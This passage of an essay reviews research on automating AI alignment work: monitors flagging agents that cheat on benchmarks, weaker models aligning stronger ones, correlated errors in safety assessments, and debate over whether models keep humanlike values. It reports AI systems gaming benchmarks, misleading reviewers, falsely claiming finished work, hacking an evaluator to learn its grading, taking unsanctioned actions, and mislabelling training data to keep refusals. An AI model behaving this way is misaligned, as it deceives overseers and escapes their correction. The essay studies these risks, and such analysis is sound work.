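| The rules on data | Barred agents from using benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers |

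The study tested one of these inputs by giving agents a single benchmark to improve on, and the methods they found then failed to generalise. People's choice of several different benchmarks therefore mattered. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

### Cheating, and a model that trains its successor

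An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one flagged method reached the top three for the fault it targeted, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

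These figures are reassuring about the reported results, but they include only the cheating the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so the researcher and its reviewers may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The main target models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. Two runs of a week each, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, also reduced all ten faults. In an experiment more relevant to automated AI research, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

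So a weaker model can do much of the work of aligning a stronger one. But the early version had already been through some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit that produced the 65%. Anthropic's full training also had to address many problems outside the ten. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a successor would probably go through.

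### Research that has no reliable score

The revised title limits the study's claim to "well-characterized" failures, which researchers can already define and measure. Alignment researchers also have to judge what they can infer from a good test result about situations nobody can safely test.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call such problems "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. They describe a process in which people and one generation of agents assess whether the next is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, developers release the new agents, which then help assess the generation after them.

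The assessment could be badly wrong even if every agent involved is trying to help. An individual study may contain a mistake, or people may combine sound studies as if they were independent when they share an assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 20% chance of being misaligned. Ten studies look for signs of misalignment. An aligned model always passes, and a misaligned one passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

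0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on a method that can't detect this kind of misalignment. A misaligned model then passes all ten about 10% of the time, and the remaining risk is

0.2 × 0.101 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.101) ≈ 2.5%.

That is about a hundred times higher, although the studies reported the same results. Running more studies of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

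Real safety assessments have to combine evidence in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models. It supports this with four weaker claims, worded as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One relies on experience with earlier models and another on tests of the current ones. If Anthropic's tests have missed the same problem for years, both would be wrong for the same reason.

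Human research has these faults too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in work by AI. Training an agent to win human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and some of these won't resemble human ones. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

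For now, people make most of the important judgements. They choose the targets, decide whether a benchmark result means anything outside the benchmark, and write the safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues describe a later stage in which agents invent the measures and write the assessments, while people act more like a research funder. A flaw in one of the agents' measures would then affect all the work that relied on that measure.

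### How far could measurable research take us?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, compares three kinds of work by how people evaluate them:

- **"Number go up":** A clear measure improves or doesn't, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.
- **Normal science:** Researchers interpret experiments, make predictions and check them against new data.
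- **Conceptual research:** Neither experiments nor formal proofs settle the matter, so people mostly have to think about it, as in philosophy.

Carlsmith puts much alignment research in the second category, ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging. He suggests automating the first two kinds of work and using the results to make the third safer to automate. For example, researchers could study whether a model that learns from easy problems also gives honest answers to harder ones that people can still check. The findings would be some evidence about how the model behaves on problems people can't check.

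People can also evaluate the process that produced a piece of work. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager who can find accidental bugs in an employee's code but not ones the employee has deliberately hidden. The review is still useful if the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. Similarly, people could rely on research they only partly understand if they had good evidence about the motives of the AI that did it. But a scheming AI might manipulate that evidence.

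Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success on easier tasks will be enough. If people can't recognise a correct answer to the hard task, they can't measure whether the ability carried over. Breaking the task into smaller ones may help, but some parts will still need difficult judgements, and people will then have to combine answers whose errors are related.

I find Carlsmith's plan reasonable while people still make the final judgements, but much less reassuring if they stop. The study by Chen and colleagues supports the first step, since agents can improve a score that people have chosen well. It provides little evidence about whether agents can choose the score, because people did that for them.

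### Less time to notice mistakes

Even if people stay involved, they may not be able to keep up with what the AI systems write. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that a large automated laboratory with 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would get through roughly 100 million words a day. The agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read, and Lermen expects the ratio to reach about a million within four years as computing power grows.

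Human reviewers don't need to read everything, and most of it would probably be routine. But at this scale, another AI would have to choose and summarize what they see, so they would depend on that AI's alignment. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully after a long run of good results, as they often do with other automated systems.

The time between generations may shrink as well. Lermen uses a simple model in which AI's research ability, *C*, improves at a rate proportional to its current level:

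d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, so *C*(*t*) = *C*₀e^(*kt*).

Here *k* is the growth rate and *C*₀ the starting ability. This is more an assumption about the returns to research than a forecast. Lermen acknowledges that slow experiments, limited hardware or a shortage of good ideas might prevent such growth. If it happened, people would have less and less time to study each model before a much more capable one replaced it.

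Lermen argues that automation will also speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because capabilities are easier to score. Chen and colleagues show that some alignment work can move quickly too. But their experiments lasted 30 minutes each, and they warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Progress on those failures would be slower. Carlsmith points out that reward hacking and sycophancy also hinder capabilities research, so developers have commercial reasons to solve them. But a mistake in a safety assessment might not allow a second attempt, whereas one in capabilities research usually wastes a training run.

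### The case that humanlike values will last

This would all matter less if the AI systems doing the research had good values and passed them on. Optimists such as Adrià Garriga-Alonso start from the premise that language models learn to understand human values from a huge record of how people think and what they care about. On the persona selection account, post-training then only has to pick out a good character.

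Another premise is that each generation will be only somewhat more capable than the last. People and their existing models can then examine the new model, find what is missing, and add it to the training data or the written specification. An aligned model would presumably want its successor to be aligned too, and would be better than people at finding subtle faults.

Parts of this case have decent evidence. The models that Tice and colleagues trained kept their choices in written dilemmas through further training on neutral data, and Gemini's safety properties were largely in place before reinforcement learning. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 shows that a model can help align a slightly stronger one. Chen and colleagues report that 74% of their agents' methods used the target model's own writing, with no stronger model to imitate, so the target could often already produce the better behaviour.

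The premise about small steps may be the weakest. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If people can't tell how large a step is, they will find it harder to decide how much extra checking it needs.

### The case that they will weaken

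Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that today's models are a poor guide to future AI. When he made this argument in early 2025, publicly available models improved mainly because people gave them more data, more computing power and better training methods. Humans, by contrast, went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains, by producing new ideas, keeping those that made sense and building on them for generations.

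Byrnes expects future AI to learn in this open-ended way. Its concepts and options would then keep changing, and a motive it had learned earlier would have to survive each change. A model that learned to be helpful in familiar situations might interpret "helpful" quite differently once it has ideas that no person has had. The shift to open-ended learning needn't come from automated AI research, although AI systems doing research could well find the new method.

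The other part of the argument is that models may lose some human scruples as reinforcement learning replaces human text. A model that imitates people inherits some of their scruples, because people usually act on them. Reinforcement learning rewards a result even if a decent person wouldn't have obtained it that way. Byrnes and others who share this view expect the influence of imitation to fade as developers rely more on learning from outcomes.

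The formula behind preference training, with its penalty for moving away from the starting model, shows when this would happen. Suppose a model that learned from human text cheats on 1% of tasks, and cheating earns one extra point of reward, which multiplies the odds of cheating by e^(1/*β*). (These numbers are invented.)

| Strength of the penalty, *β* | Cheating after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
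| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The human contribution is the same in each row, but it matters less as the penalty weakens. If cheating earned no extra reward, the rate would stay at 1% in all three rows. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether bad conduct makes it easier to reach the outcomes that developers reward.

Sometimes they are. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. We would expect such behaviour if training had taught the agents to care about the score, though the incident alone doesn't show that it did.

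Models have also gone too far in pursuit of a task. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. The researcher Ajeya Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after such incidents.

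### How the two sides answer each other

Optimists can reply that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reward bad conduct. In the OpenAI study by Jagadeesh and colleagues, adding a small share of conversations that rewarded good traits improved behaviour well beyond those conversations. Developers can also specify what they want in far more detail than evolution did through humans' basic drives, which only roughly match reproductive success. They can inspect and correct the model during training. A motive that refers to a general concept, such as honesty, may also carry over to new situations better than a simple drive would.

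Byrnes accepts that developers can do better than evolution, but argues that a motive that works across today's situations may still fail when the model starts to revise its own ideas. He adds that studying models from before this change can't settle the question. The agents that update their own notes and tools offer only a limited preview, since most of their failures looked more like misapplied shortcuts than new values.

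He also doubts that people could keep control by asking the AI for advice and making the decisions themselves. If the AI understands the problem much better than they do, it has to decide what is relevant, which comparisons are fair and how to explain them. These choices involve values, so people would be relying on the AI's values as well as its knowledge.

An aligned model also would not necessarily help with every correction. Lynch and colleagues found that Claude models mislabelled transcripts more often when a correct label would help train out refusals they seemed to agree with. A model like that might protect mistaken values in its successor as firmly as good ones.

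Existing evidence gives some support to the optimists' view of how ordinary further training affects broad preferences. It doesn't support much confidence about a long series of AI generations, because no experiment has run one without people choosing the goals and checking the results. The two sides also disagree about how future AI will learn, and studying the values of present models can't settle that.

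### Aligned, or not capable enough?

The record of today's models is good evidence about alignment only to the extent that a misaligned model would have behaved differently. METR looked at this in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

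They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it isn't an independent measurement of the models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic itself raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August.

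METR's conclusion doesn't mean the models are secretly misaligned. Current models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or act on them clumsily, so if severe misalignment were common, researchers would probably have seen more of it. But a model that can't carry out a serious plan without people noticing may cause no catastrophe, whatever its values. Its clean record is therefore better evidence about its abilities than about how it would behave if it were more capable.

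An AI that can run a research programme without people will be much more capable than the models METR reviewed, so developers can't trust it on the grounds that it has the same limits. They would need better evidence about its values while doing less of the checking themselves. Benchmark scores may not provide that evidence, since Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. The most direct test would be to give a highly capable model a real opportunity to cause serious harm and see whether it does, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can do that safely.
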